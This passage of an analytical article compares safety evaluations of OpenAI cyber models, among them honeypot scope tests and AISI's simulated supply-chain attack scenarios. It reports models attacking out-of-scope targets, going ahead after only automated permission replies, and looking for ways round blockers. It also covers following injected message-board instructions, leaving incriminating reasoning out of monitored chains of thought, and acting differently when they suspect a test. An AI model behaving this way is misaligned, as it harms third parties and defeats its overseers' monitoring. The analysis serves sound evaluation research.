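The two sets of results are probably not comparable. GPT-5.6-Cyber started from Sol, yet its rate is a tenth of Sol's. Its security training may have lowered the rate, but OpenAI emphasised skill and fewer refusals when it announced the model. The difference more likely comes from the tests, since the September figures are from problems that OpenAI selected for their difficulty, with the models reasoning at maximum effort.

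Much of the fall from 5.51 to 0.07 per cent may come from the base model rather than from GPT-6 Cyber's own scope training. GPT-6 Cyber started from Astra, which had made no attacks on the planted flag in September. OpenAI would need to publish Astra's score on the November test to separate the effect of the scope training from that of the base model.

OpenAI describes Astra's training only in outline. The model trained on many varied examples of how OpenAI's written principles apply in practice, and training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks. OpenAI says it did not build honeypot exercises to match this test or reproduce the incident. If so, Astra's result is evidence that restraint can carry over to new situations, as cheating can.

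It is less clear how closely GPT-6 Cyber's training resembled the test. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the training included a simulated evaluation that mimicked the Hugging Face incident. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* says that OpenAI trained the model to stay within authorised targets, and mentions the incident only as a source for the safety test. CyberScoop may have been referring to that test. But if the model practised on a copy of the incident, its 99.93 per cent result partly reflects familiarity and is weaker evidence of how it would behave in situations it hasn't seen.

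The number of runs matters too when violations are this rare. A rate of 0.07 per cent is about one run in 1,400, so a single run could account for the difference between 99.93 and 100 per cent. Even if OpenAI saw no violations in 1,400 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.2 per cent.

A small rate can still cause trouble when many agents run at once. With 1,200 independent agents, roughly the number that used the message board, the chance of at least one violation is

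1 − (1 − 0.0007)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57

At GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate, about 66 of the 1,200 agents would go out of scope. But agents that can exchange messages aren't independent, and one could lead many others out of scope. OpenAI tested for this with a simulated message board full of improper instructions. Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs, while Astra read the board but followed none of them.

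### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI got a much less reassuring result when it tested Astra before release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes simulated security challenges, each with a specified target, and measures how often the model attacks something else, such as the people who maintain an open-source project. A language model wrote the scenarios and other models simulated the results of the agent's actions, so nobody was at risk. According to OpenAI's system card, internet access appeared to be on by accident, and earlier attempts at the challenge had failed.

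Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off.

In a group of runs likely to go out of scope, Astra considered the scope every time in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting). It asked for permission in 81 per cent of cases, which neither older model ever did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 27 per cent of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that they were automated. Training a model to ask for permission is of limited use unless it also learns to wait for a real answer.

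The wording of the task strongly affected how often Astra showed the behaviour. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12.0 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

AISI wrote 100 scenarios and also used a subset of 10 that had most often led GPT-6 out of scope. The 29.2 per cent may come from that subset, which would explain why it is so much higher than 12.0 per cent. If so, it is close to a worst-case rate, and the comparison with Sol is somewhat unfair to Astra, because nobody picked the ten scenarios on which Sol behaved worst.

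### Can Astra be better aligned and attack more often?

OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and has evidence from several kinds of task. The table shows some of OpenAI's results alongside AISI's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
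| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious misalignment flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on them. For the coding row, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and reran them with each model in a simulated workspace. Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

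Both sets of results can be right because they cover different situations. Office work and everyday coding rarely involve an impossible security challenge with apparent internet access, so a model can improve in most of its work and get worse in that one setting. The honeypot test is closer to AISI's test, but it covers only two services planted inside the test system. Astra may have learned to leave testing software alone without learning to be as cautious with strangers' projects.

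Skill could explain part of the gap between Astra and Sol in AISI's test, because the test counts only completed attacks. If both models started an attack in 30 per cent of runs, Sol would reach 6.3 per cent by completing 21 per cent of its attacks, and Astra would reach 29.2 per cent by completing about 97 per cent. A more capable model can therefore do more damage even if it starts attacks no more often. However, AISI also found that Astra engaged in various unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so skill probably does not explain the whole gap.

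OpenAI's coding result may also make Astra look better behaved than it is. OpenAI used a monitor to look for misbehaviour in the model's chain of thought, and it acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The monitor may therefore have missed some violations. This matters less for tests that score a model's actions, such as the honeypot. Flags for searching for credentials became more frequent, which is a particularly bad sign for a security agent.

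### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes both sides' evidence harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6 per cent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed these signs, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can't detect evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

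Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates of evaluation awareness. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples. Partly for this reason, Apollo says the low rates of misbehaviour it observed are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nothing it does is real. When Astra reasoned about the test on the honeypot problems, it mostly considered whether the task was impossible on purpose. Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was constructed but still attacked the planted flag in more than half of its runs, so suspecting a test evidently doesn't guarantee restraint.

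In AISI's scenarios, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. Let a be the share of runs in which it believes this, v₁ its attack rate in those runs, and v₀ its rate in the others. The observed rate is

a · v₁ + (1 − a) · v₀

Suppose the model thinks the targets are fake 80 per cent of the time. An observed attack rate of 29.2 per cent could then mean that it attacks equally often whatever it believes, or that it attacks 36.5 per cent of the time when it thinks the targets are fake and never when it thinks they are real. The second case would be much less alarming, provided the model can tell real targets from fake ones. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went out of scope.

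For now, an operator's easiest precaution is to write down what is out of bounds, which prevented nearly all of the attacks in AISI's scenarios. Some attacks still happened, so the operator also needs sandboxing and monitoring. AISI warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping sandboxes and harder to oversee.
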